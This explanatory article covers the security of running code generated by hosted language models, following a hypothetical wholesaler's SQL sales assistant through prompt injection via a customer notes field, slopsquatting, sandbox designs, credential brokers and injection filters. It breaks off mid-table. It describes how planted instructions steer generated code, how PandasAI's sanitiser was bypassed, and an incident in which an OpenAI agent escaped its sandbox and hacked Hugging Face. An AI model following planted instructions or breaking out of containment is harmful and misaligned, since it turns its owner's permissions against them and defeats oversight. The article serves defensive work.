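# Running code written by an outside AI model: how hostile content gets in and how it is contained

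## How a trusted program comes to run an outside model's code

A large language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces more text. Program code is text, so the model can write database queries and scripts, and software can pass them straight to a machine that runs them. Many companies have built systems that do this. The model usually sits on the servers of a supplier such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which sells access over the internet. The code runs on the customer's own machines, next to the customer's data, often without anyone reading it first.

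This creates an unusual security problem, because companies normally run programs that their own staff wrote or that they bought from a vendor and tested. Here, every request brings a new program, written by an outside model that the company does not control and that may have just read text by people who want to harm the company.

### The sales assistant

Suppose a wholesaler's sales staff can query the customer database in plain English. The database has a customer table and an order table. Each customer's record includes a notes field, where the company's website copies whatever the customer typed in the order form's comments box.

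A manager types: "Who have been our twenty largest customers in the north since July? Give me a chart." The assistant, an ordinary program on the company's server, builds a longer text around this question. It adds some standing instructions, a description of the tables, and a few sample rows, so that the model can see how the company writes its dates and the names of its regions. It sends all this to a hosted model. Back come a short Python script, which draws a bar chart, and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

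```
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.amount) AS total
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND c.region = 'North'
GROUP BY c.name
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 20;
```

The server runs the query, hands the rows to the script, runs the script and shows the manager the chart.

The hosted model is the *generator*. It writes the code, and the wholesaler can neither inspect its workings nor decide when the supplier replaces it with a new version. The program on the server is the *executor*. It runs the generated code and holds the things worth stealing or breaking, which here are the database password, the customer records and the right to write files and send email. The *trust boundary* between the two separates the parts the owner relies on from the parts that may be hostile. The question goes out across this boundary and the code comes back in.

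The notes field is in the company's own database, which would put it on the trusted side, but strangers wrote its contents. Much of the trouble described below starts from this mismatch.

Programs have long fetched values from outside services, such as an exchange rate or a weather forecast, and normally their own code already determines how those values are used. The sales assistant instead gets back code that determines what to do. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026), a study of generated code for analysing electricity grids, points out that the model may send back any Python at all, and that the script runs with all the permissions of the system running it. If the server has permission to delete the order table, the script can delete it too, unless something stops it.

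### Why companies accept the arrangement

The most capable models are mostly available only as a hosted service, so a company that wants to use one has to send its questions to an outside provider. It doesn't have to run code the model writes, though. The wholesaler could instead give the model a fixed set of functions, known as tools ("look up a customer", "add up the orders"), to choose from. Many systems work this way. The model outputs a small structured message with a tool's name and arguments, the company's program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose the next tool.

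This is slow and makes the model process a lot of text. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) measured both problems for tools offered through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Tasks that needed several tool servers ran one call at a time, even when the calls did not depend on each other, and each round sent the accumulated text through the model again. The input also grew roughly in proportion to the number of tools available. Suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, so the repetition adds expense as well as delay.

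Having the model write code removes most of the rounds. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a design in which the model writes one program for the whole job, including the tool calls, their order and the arithmetic in between. The program runs in a separate environment and only the final result goes back to the model, so the sales assistant's model doesn't have to read ten thousand order lines to add them up.

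In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) measured the saving on 119 test tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools for work such as billing, chat and stock-keeping. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did each task once with separate tool calls and once by writing scripts. Scripts cut the number of tokens by 84% for Qwen3.8-27B, 70% for Gemma-4-26B and 90% for Nemotron-3-Nano. The success rate rose from 86% to 99% for Qwen and from 36% to 56% for Nemotron, and barely changed for Gemma. Rai ran these fairly small models on local hardware, so the exact percentages may not apply to a large hosted model, but the reason for the saving does.

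*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting firm PwC, compares writing a script with making separate tool calls, using 14 hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI and 309 tasks from a standard benchmark. Scripts matched or beat separate calls for 11 of the models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. Three older OpenAI models lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote line breaks as literal characters, which made any script longer than one line fail. Scripts helped most when a task needed many calls. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to issue many separate calls at once, it began to drop some at around 70, but with a script it still made all of them at 100.

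The commercial case is good and gets better as models improve, but the evidence comes from settings with little at stake. The functions in the PwC test contacted no outside service and only returned their arguments, and Rai's company was fictional. Felendler and colleagues, whom Rai cites, reported that the same family of designs saves tokens and reduces delay but has a larger attack surface, meaning more places an attacker can target.

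### Prompt injection

The most important attack here is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a program pastes it unchecked into its own query, and the database treats it as part of the command. Attackers may use prompt injection to steal data, trigger unauthorised actions, skew the model's answers or exhaust the system's resources.

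Some writers separate direct injection, where the attacker types the question, from indirect injection, where the attacker wrote other text that the system feeds to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat them as one problem. The difference still matters for the wholesaler, because its managers already have access to the customer records and have little reason to trick the assistant, while its customers lack that access but can write in the notes field.

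Suppose a customer places a small order and writes a passage addressed to an AI model in the comments box. The website saves the passage in that customer's notes. Some weeks later, the manager asks about the northern region, and the assistant happens to pick this customer's record as one of its sample rows. The model now receives a single stretch of text containing the company's instructions, the description of the tables, the customer's passage and the manager's question. A human reader would easily see which parts are instructions and which are data, but the model has only learned tendencies to go by. Suppliers train their models to resist planted instructions, which helps, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class such training as a heuristic that gives some protection without a guarantee.

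If the model follows the planted passage, the code it returns does more than the manager asked. It may read extra records, change some of them, or send them elsewhere. The server runs the code with the company's permissions, so the stranger needs neither a password nor a connection to the database. Since the code can also draw the chart correctly, the manager may not notice anything wrong.

An attacker can plant text in the notes field or in anything else that ends up in the model's input, including web pages, incoming emails, error messages and the descriptions that come with third-party tools. Rai tested a poisoned tool description on a side component, a language model that only chose which tools the main model would see, and found that the description could steer it completely. In every case, the attacker's text has to reach the model before the model writes the code.

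Programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection. They send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database treats it as a value whatever it contains. This remedy does not carry over to prompt injection, because the stranger's words need not appear in the generated code. A search of the script for suspicious phrases from the comments box could therefore find none. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) draws this distinction between the security of web applications and that of systems built on language models. Attackers insert harmful content directly into web systems, whereas in the newer systems the model itself produces the harmful content, and other components often consume it automatically. Prompt injection can also lead to SQL injection, since *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a server that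 executes generated SQL is exposed to SQL injection through the model.

### Why valid code proves so little

The executor checks code before running it, but these checks don't reliably detect hostile code. A database checks that a query is grammatical, that the tables and columns exist, and that the login has permission to read them. Python won't run a script with syntax errors.

Deleting the line `AND c.region = 'North'` from the query above leaves valid SQL that reports on customers in every region. Whether that is right depends on what the manager asked for, which the database never receives. Similarly, a script that emails a list of customers to an outside address is a serious breach if the manager asked for a bar chart, but the same script is routine if the manager asked to send the list to the company's printing firm. Whether code is hostile depends on how it relates to the request,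 so inspecting the code alone cannot, in general, determine whether it is hostile.

Permissions help less than expected because the assistant must be able to answer any reasonable question about any customer, so its login needs access to every customer's data. A query that retrieves more data than it should is therefore still allowed.

Giving the executor the question as well as the code would help only somewhat, because questions are vague ("largest" could mean by revenue or by number of orders) and honest mistakes look much like attacks. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* lists as a separate hazard output that passes every check but silently analyses the wrong network or operating point. An executor that cannot catch such errors when no attacker is involved is unlikely to catch a wrong answer designed to look right.

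### What models write when data contains a command

How readily do models write dangerous code in the first place? One of the few direct measurements comes from Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, a catalogue of 41 ways in which text can lead a model astray. In the test that concerns code generation, the model received a settings file in JSON, a common text format for data, along with a request for a Python script to process it. One field of the file, a hook for something to do at start-up, contained a command for the operating system. Schwarz ran 100 trials on each of three hosted models, every trial in a fresh session with the supplier's default settings, and scored four things:

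| What the reply did | DeepSeek V3.2-exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised the command in the file | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Wrote code that would run it | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Also made that code sturdier | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Refused, citing the risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row matters most. It counts replies whose Python would start a process using text taken from the settings file. With 100 trials the statistical uncertainty is small, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. The third row deserves less weight than Schwarz's label for it, "policy-override behavior", suggests. A model earned the point by adding things like error handling, a time limit or logging, which are ordinary good programming habits. The row does show that the dangerous scripts were well made.

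These numbers measure only what the models wrote, not what would have happened on a real server, because Schwarz never executed any of the code and gave the models no tools. The trials date from August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. A larger problem is that Schwarz withheld the original prompt for safety reasons. The version in the paper's appendix tells the model to treat such fields as untrusted and not to execute them, which is the opposite of what the test must have asked for or at least allowed. Without the original wording, we can't tell whether the request was for a script that puts the settings file into effect, including the start-up hook. If it was, a model that wrote one was doing what its user wanted, and its fault was to give no warning.

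Another test in the same paper suggests that the distinction matters. The models had to analyse a C++ program in which a disabled section contained a planted instruction to multiply two large numbers, a harmless stand-in for something worse. DeepSeek followed it in 53% of trials, Gemini in 28% and GPT-4o in none. This is closer to prompt injection proper, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to examine. The rates are lower than those in the table and vary widely between models. The near-perfect scores in the table are better read as evidence of a different weakness. When asked to connect a data file to a program, these models wrote programs that trusted the file.

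By then, the whole chain from text to execution had already been demonstrated in a real product. In 2024 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-5565, in Vanna.AI, a Python library that turns plain questions into SQL much as the sales assistant does (*Prompts Go Rogue* is JFrog's own account). A crafted question could make the library run arbitrary Python instead of the code meant to draw a chart, and the setting that allowed this was on by default (US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*). The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection Flaw* (2024) reported a severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

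### Other ways in

Hostile code can also reach the executor without any planted text. Someone may have tampered with the model, for instance through its training data, so that it writes harmful code under certain conditions. Or someone may alter a sound answer after it leaves the supplier. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) excludes both cases, on the grounds that intercepting encrypted traffic requires a far more capable attacker. It studies an easier attack, in which an outsider interferes with a user's account or browser so that an honest supplier's model produces flawed code.

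An attacker can also exploit the model's ordinary mistakes. Python scripts usually rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that a computer can download by name from a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist. Anyone with an email address can register a new name, and neither registry reviews first uploads, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, register one, upload malicious code under it and wait for a script to install it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. The attacker needs no contact with the wholesaler or its supplier and does not have to put anything hostile in the model's input.

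The newest rates come from Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Churilov asked five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and checked the package names in their replies against the live registries in November. Invented packages made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions, and 2.2% to 3.4% of replies contained at least one. Every model had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, so a sales assistant that runs on Python is more exposed. Spracklen and colleagues had asked 2024 models the same questions and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new group, does about as well as the others, but the best of the five is no better than the best model of 2024.

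All five models also invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several suppliers. Attackers have been slow to take advantage. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, roughly 1%, had been registered about six months later, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of those to protect users. Churilov confirmed malware behind only one of the 25 but had not inspected the contents of most. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

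Checking that a package exists before installing it is a weak precaution, because the attack works by registering a package under the invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small, locally run models were already on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes of real packages. (Churilov's rates exclude such cases, because they count only names that had no package behind them when the model wrote them.) The wholesaler's risk depends largely on whether the executor is set to download packages. If the server downloads any package a script names, an invented name can bring in a stranger's code. If it offers only the packages the company has already installed, the same script stops with an error message and the manager doesn't get a chart.

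## The case for isolating the code where it runs

Blocking package downloads limits one thing a script can do. Supporters of a broader approach assume that any generated code may be hostile. Instead of trying to judge each script, they run every one in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses and processes the code can reach, so that even the worst script can do little.

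With this approach it no longer matters why the code is bad. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI coding tools that treats the AI as an attacker with full control of everything inside, whatever its reason for turning hostile. A planted passage in the notes field, a tampered model, an altered answer and an honest blunder all lead to a script that tries to do something it shouldn't, and in each case the script faces the same barrier. Hostile code was so hard to recognise because someone had to guess what the manager really wanted, and isolation removes the need to guess.

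NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends putting the limits in the operating system. The assistant's own program can check a command before starting it, but it can't see or control any other program that command starts. Attackers therefore often use a permitted program to launch a forbidden one. Limits in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

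### What the script still shares with the server

To open a file, use the network or start another program, a script must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who can exploit a bug in it may be able to take over the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the server's kernel and other software the script can reach. The kinds of sandbox, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a restricted interpreter, WebAssembly, a container, gVisor and a small virtual machine.

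A restricted interpreter is a version of Python that blocks or omits dangerous functions. The script usually runs inside the assistant's process and shares its memory, permissions and the server's kernel, so one overlooked function can expose everything the assistant holds. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* warns that attackers can usually get around such restrictions, because ordinary Python libraries contain indirect routes to the blocked functions.

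WebAssembly is a compact program format that web browsers can run. A WebAssembly program gets one continuous block of memory and cannot access anything outside it unless the runtime, the software that runs the program, grants access to a specific file or other resource. The runtime is itself a program on the server that relies on the server's kernel, and a bug in the runtime could let the code escape. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes WebAssembly for financial systems, therefore overstates this isolation by calling it "bulletproof".

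NVIDIA suggests moving the runtime off the server. Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, runs in a browser, so the wholesaler's server could send the script to the manager's browser, which would run it and draw the chart. A hostile script would then have no access to the server or to other managers' work. It could still read the rows behind the chart, and web pages can normally send requests over the network, so the company would have to restrict those requests too.

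A container is a group of processes that the kernel provides with a separate view of files, network and other processes. Containers are efficient and easy to deploy, but they all use the server's kernel, so a kernel bug exposed in one container is present in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running AI agents on company servers, calls for stronger isolation than a standard container when the agents execute generated code. *Type-Checked Compliance* rejects containers for the same reason and prefers WebAssembly, so the ranking of containers and WebAssembly is debatable.

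gVisor, an open-source project, places a second kernel between the script and the server. This kernel runs as an ordinary program. When the script makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and handles it with its own code, which its developers wrote from scratch in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. If the script asks for its process number, for example, gVisor looks the number up in its own list, and the request never reaches the server's kernel. Sometimes gVisor has to make system calls itself, but it makes only a limited set and never passes the script's calls straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and Linux, which share no code. The drawbacks are that programs with many system calls run more slowly, and that some software needs kernel features gVisor doesn't provide.

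A virtual machine gives the script its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the separation. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that can start quickly. *Tracekit Box* uses the Firecracker microVM, which boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, on the grounds that nothing stronger starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Amazon and the sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also run customers' code in Firecracker. The script still shares the physical processor with the server, and the server's software carries the microVM's network traffic and imitates its devices.

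NVIDIA's guidance recommends full virtualization over gVisor and describes gVisor's guarantees as different and potentially weaker. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes that virtual machines are automatically safer, because the host software that imitates their devices can be more complicated than a system call, and a bug there is just as dangerous. Both recommend against letting untrusted code use the server's kernel directly, which is the main weakness of a plain container.

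### Outgoing traffic, credentials and leftovers

A script can send customer records over the internet without taking over the server. Prasakis therefore treats protecting the host and protecting the data inside the sandbox as separate jobs, each with its own boundary. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Vercel's account of its own product, Tuttle (2026) writes that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences".

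The usual control is a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the sandbox can't switch it off. It also filters the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, because those lookups can carry data out.

Tuttle suggests installing packages during a trusted set-up stage, then cutting off access to the package registry before the generated code runs. This would also defeat the invented-package attack, as long as the company, not the script, chooses what to install.

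A list of approved addresses gives only limited protection, however. Docker, whose software made containers popular, warns that the network filter in its sandbox product checks where traffic is going but not what it contains. If a company approves a broad site such as GitHub, where anyone can publish, a script may be able to send data out through it.

Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, need separate treatment. Programmers often store them in environment variables, which are settings that any program in the same environment can read. If a hostile script sends a key to an attacker, the attacker can keep using it long after the sandbox is deleted. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and having a separate service, called a credential broker, issue short-lived ones that cover only the current task.

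*Tracekit Box* keeps the real key out of the sandbox. The microVM holds a placeholder, and a program on the host replaces it with the real key only in requests to specified addresses. The program also removes the key from any reply. A hostile script can still misuse the key while it runs by sending requests to those addresses, but it can't obtain the key itself.

The last precaution is to delete the sandbox after each run. Otherwise files, cached credentials and data from earlier jobs pile up, and a hostile script can leave something behind for the next job. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a shared one can spread contamination between users.

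### The sales assistant in a sandbox

If the wholesaler adopts all of this, its server starts a new microVM for every question. The microVM contains Python, a charting library and any other packages the company has chosen. It has no network connection and no credentials, and the server limits its memory and running time. The server runs the SQL query, copies the resulting rows into the microVM and starts the script. When the script finishes, the server takes out one picture and deletes the microVM.

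The database runs the SQL query outside the sandbox, using the assistant's login, so isolating the Python script doesn't contain a hostile query. The company has to limit the query separately, by giving the assistant a login that can read the customer and order tables but can't change them.

With both limits in place, generated code can't delete the order table, send email or read files on the server unless it finds a flaw in the database or the sandbox. It can still do the following:

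- The query can read any record in the two tables, including the notes and customers outside the north.
- The script can read every row that the query returned.
- The script controls the picture. It can leave out a customer, change a total or add a line of text that the attacker wants the manager to read.
- The script can waste the processor time and memory it has, in which case the manager gets an error message.

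The customer who planted the instructions may still be able to spoil the chart but can do little else, because the only thing that leaves the sandbox is a picture, which goes to a manager who already has access to the records. The remaining weakness is that the sandbox does not check whether the answer is accurate.

### Why NVIDIA gave up on cleaning the code

An alternative to isolating code is to remove the dangerous parts of a script before running it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team tested this approach in a system much like the sales assistant. During a routine review, the team examined an internal analytics tool built on PandasAI, a Python library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. PandasAI cleaned the code first to keep out dangerous operations.

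The team got past the cleaning by reaching dangerous functions through libraries that PandasAI trusted, which had loaded libraries it didn't trust. The team could run its own commands on the system by crafting the text sent to the model. The flaw in Vanna.AI that JFrog disclosed in 2024 had a similar effect.

Attempts to repair PandasAI went on for a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more problems in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first set of fixes in July. On 20 November they confirmed that the fixes stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new version that got past them. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, issued an official identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025.

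NVIDIA concluded that closing one loophole at a time would not work. The model writes new code for every request, and rules drawn up in advance can't anticipate every route through the libraries that the code may use. The maintainers later added a check in which a language model judges whether the code is safe, and NVIDIA considers that check open to bypass too. They also released an extension that runs the code in a container, which NVIDIA regards as the structural remedy. (By its own guidance a container is still one of the weaker choices, because it shares the host's kernel.)

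This is good evidence against relying on a filter to make ordinary Python safe. It is weaker evidence against a checker that accepts only a small language designed to be easy to check. NVIDIA also has an interest here, since it offers sandboxing tools. It still recommends cleaning as an extra layer, because cleaning stops careless attacks.

### Checking that a sandbox works

A well-designed sandbox can still be misconfigured. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. It also cites a study of the sandbox in OpenAI's GPT system, in which files uploaded in one session were accessible from another.

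To find such mistakes, Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 Python tests, each simulating something hostile code might try. Nineteen look for information about the machine, its folders and its files. Seventeen try to read, change or take control of files, and eight try to contact the outside world. The other seven attempt damaging acts such as gaining administrator rights, filling the disk or shutting the system down.

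The tests ran on Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems that has to run code from outsiders. Dyff runs untrusted code in a container with gVisor, where the code has an ordinary user's rights and read-only copies of the data. Dyff also blocks nearly all network traffic and limits computing resources and running time.

| What the tests tried | Result on Dyff |
| --- | --- |
| Contact the outside world | Dyff blocked every attempt |
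| Carry out damaging acts | Dyff blocked every attempt |
| Write to system folders | Possible in two, for temporary files and for information about running processes |
| Read environment variables | Possible, and some contained keys and network addresses |

The last row led to a review of whether the code needed access to those variables. The network block would have made the keys harder to steal, which is a reason to use both controls.

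When the researchers ran the tests directly on a laptop, the attempts to contact the outside world and the attempt to shut down the system all succeeded. An attacker on such a machine doesn't need to find a flaw, because the operating system carries out the script's commands.

These results come from one platform and show whether its settings worked, not how strong its isolation was. None of the 51 tests checks for unknown bugs in gVisor or the Linux kernel. For safety, Rabin and colleagues replaced many of the risky actions with harmless checks, such as checking whether the code had permission to change a file instead of changing it. A company could run such tests whenever it alters its sandbox, but passing them wouldn't show that the sandbox could stop a skilled attacker.

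### Cost, rigid rules and half-finished jobs

Isolation takes time and effort. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. It proposes using restrictions built into Linux instead, which start in under 10 milliseconds, though the script then shares the host's kernel. NVIDIA says in its guidance that the delay from virtualization is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. That seems right for the sales assistant, since a manager who has already waited for a model to write the script will hardly notice a few hundred milliseconds more.

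Effort may be the bigger obstacle. In an informal survey of 68 AI coding tool users from Prasakis's own network and university, fewer than 40% ran the tools in a sandbox on their personal computers. The wholesaler would have to set up its sandbox once, for one kind of job, which is easier than fitting a sandbox around everything a programmer does in a day.

That narrow job also makes sandbox rules easier to write. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI systems that write code, notes that fixed rules tend to be so strict that the AI can't finish its task, or so loose that it gets powers it doesn't need. A script that draws a chart needs some rows, a charting library and somewhere to save a picture, so the company can write strict rules without breaking the script. Such rules would be much harder to write for an assistant that also books deliveries and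 answers customers' emails.

*LACUNA* (2026), which proposes checking code before it runs, argues that containers, virtual machines and restricted interpreters act only while a script is running. If the sandbox stops a script halfway, deleting the sandbox removes any files inside it but can't recall an email or reverse a change in another system. The sales assistant only reads data, so if its script stops early, the manager just doesn't get a chart. The objection becomes serious once an assistant can place orders or issue refunds.

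### When the sandbox itself has a flaw

Several sandboxes turned out to have security flaws in 2026. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* covers reports from July that trusted programs on the host acted on files the AI had written inside the sandbox. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their tools. Google rated two findings in its tool Antigravity as hard to exploit and did not patch them.

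In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let code send data to unapproved destinations. AIR knew of no attacks that had used the flaw and said Vercel had asked for time to fix it. Credential protections can also fail. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker's sandbox product that could expose developers' real access keys. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

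Even microVMs can fail to isolate code. In August, Vercel opened a million-dollar public challenge to find weaknesses in its sandbox. The challenge led to the discovery of a Linux flaw that let code in a microVM read the host's memory. Linux's developers have merged a fix (The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026)).

Supporters of isolation can fairly answer that a flawed sandbox is far better than none. An attacker has to get hostile code into the system and know of an unpatched flaw, and one update can fix that flaw for every customer. The wholesaler's arrangement also avoids some of the problems described in the July reports. Those coding tools share a project folder with the programmer's computer, where other programs read it, whereas the sales assistant only needs to pass back a picture. The server should accept nothing else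 and should never run anything that comes out of the sandbox.

Isolation may become less reliable as models get better at breaking out. Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent found and combined several vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent like that can learn from each failed attempt and try again. The script in the sales assistant has little chance to explore, because it runs once, without a network connection, in a machine that the server then deletes. That protection is weaker if someone has tampered with the model and prepared a working escape in advance.

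### Data that the code is allowed to read

Isolation alone doesn't keep an attacker away from data that the script needs for its job. gVisor's developers say that an attacker who controls a program in the sandbox can still access whatever the owner let the sandbox reach. Hiding the customer records from the model doesn't change this, because the script still has to read them.

Even when the network is blocked, data can leave by other routes, such as an agent's chat replies. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests on AI agents, most of which were connected to a chat. Strict limits on outgoing traffic slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable. But where an agent's environment contained passwords or keys, the testers could often get the agent to reveal them in its replies. Keeping such secrets out of the environment prevents this,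 but the records that a question is about have to be there for the agent to answer it.

In NVIDIA's tests, the attacker also read the agent's replies. At the wholesaler, the customer who planted the instructions never sees the chart, so the same leak would be much less useful to them. It would matter more if the company let customers use the assistant to look up their own orders. A hostile query could then return one customer's records to another even if the sandbox worked as designed.

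Data can also leak when the job itself involves sending data out. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to email a list of northern customers to the company's printing firm. The company has to let the script send data to the printer, but a network filter that checks only the destination would also let through a list of every customer in the country. Tuttle proposes routing such requests through a program that the company controls, which has to examine what each message contains and can then remove sensitive fields or refuse the request.

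## The case for filtering what passes between the parts

The program Tuttle proposes for outgoing messages is a *message filter*, which checks the text or code that crosses a trust boundary. Unlike a sandbox, a filter examines the content and may block it, alter it or let it through.

Filtering appeals mainly because a company can add a filter to a system it already runs. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares filtering with two alternatives. Training the model to ignore planted instructions requires access to its internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Redesigning the whole system for security takes a lot of engineering and rules out tasks in which the data should influence what the model does next. With a filter, the model can still write any program for any question, and the filter keeps working when the supplier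 replaces the model. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a filter built on a general-purpose model improves whenever such models do.

Supporters of filtering expect most attackers to use ordinary, known tricks. They think stopping nearly all of those is worth a fraction of a cent per task, even if the filter doesn't catch everything.

### Where a filter can stand

The sales assistant can filter at three points. The first filter can search the notes field for planted instructions before the server sends the sample rows to the generator. A second can check the returned query and script before the server runs either. A third can check each action just before it happens, such as a query reaching the database or an email leaving the company.

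Meta built filters for the first two places in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Prompt Guard, which scans text on its way to a model, and Code Shield, which checks generated code in seven programming languages for insecure programming without running it. Code Shield would not flag a securely written script that emails the wrong list. NVIDIA's long struggle with PandasAI also suggests that dangerous Python is hard to recognise by inspection.

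Checking actions avoids much of that difficulty, but every action has to pass through the filter. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an AI agent's decisions can take effect, and a gateway that checks requests to outside tools covers only a few of them. If a script opens a network connection directly, the gateway never receives a request to check. This matters a lot for generated code, because one script can perform dozens of actions after a single decision to run it. If the script runs in a microVM with no network and no passwords, it can reach the database or the mail system only by sending a request to the server, where the filter can check it.

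Companies can also use several filters together. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried 847 attacks on seven models from 2023. Filtering incoming text cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 73.2% to 41.0%. Adding a clearer separation between instructions and data lowered it to 23.4%, and adding a check on the model's answers lowered it to 8.7%. Each layer caught attacks the others had missed, which matters more than the exact figures because the models are long out of date.

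### Classifiers trained on known attacks

The filter that needs the least computation is a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an attack. Its developers train it on examples of attacks and harmless text. The company using it chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores higher.

A classifier works best on text that resembles its training examples. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 classifiers on two simulated workplaces. The first, AgentDojo, is a widely used test that gives an AI agent jobs such as paying bills and sorting email, with planted text meant to divert it. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu planted the τ-bench attacks in product names, which outside sellers write, much as the wholesaler's customers write the notes field.

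One classifier, PIGuard, had 1,116 examples from an older benchmark called BIPIA in its training data. It caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. For both tests, Liu set the threshold so that PIGuard flagged 1% of harmless text. At its normal threshold, PIGuard caught more attacks, but it also flagged the message "Password updated." with complete confidence and would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

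The best classifier, from Horizon-Labs, did much better. Its developers trained it on the kind of text agents read, and it caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will do at the wholesaler, which would have to try several on its own customer notes, as Liu recommends.

Filters have particular trouble with harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a classifier with a nearly perfect score on ordinary test data flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security topics. A wholesaler of network equipment might receive many such texts.

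### Removing the planted instructions

Blocking a whole record because of one suspicious sentence loses the rest of the record. Wang and colleagues' DataFilter deletes the planted instructions and passes on everything else.

DataFilter is a language model with eight billion parameters, small enough for a company to run itself. The researchers built its training set from about 19,000 examples, each consisting of an instruction and some data. They included every example unchanged so that the model would learn to copy harmless data. They also made three attacked versions of each, inserting an instruction from another example in a different style each time. For these, the correct output was the data without the inserted instruction. In some versions they cut the data off partway, because early models tended to invent an ending instead of just copying.

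The model also receives the user's request, which proved essential. An earlier version without the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by deleting anything that looked like an instruction. Customer notes contain many harmless instructions, such as "deliver to the back door". Deleting that instruction wouldn't affect a sales chart, but it would spoil the answer if the manager had asked which customers need special deliveries.

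PromptArmor, from Shi and colleagues, needs no training. It asks a general-purpose model to check the data for planted instructions and repeat any it finds. Ordinary software then locates that text in the data and removes it.

Wang and colleagues compared both systems with Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's classifier. All three protected GPT-4o. InjecAgent, the second benchmark in the table, has about a thousand cases in which a model reads a single tool result containing an attack.

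| | No filter | Prompt Guard 2 | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
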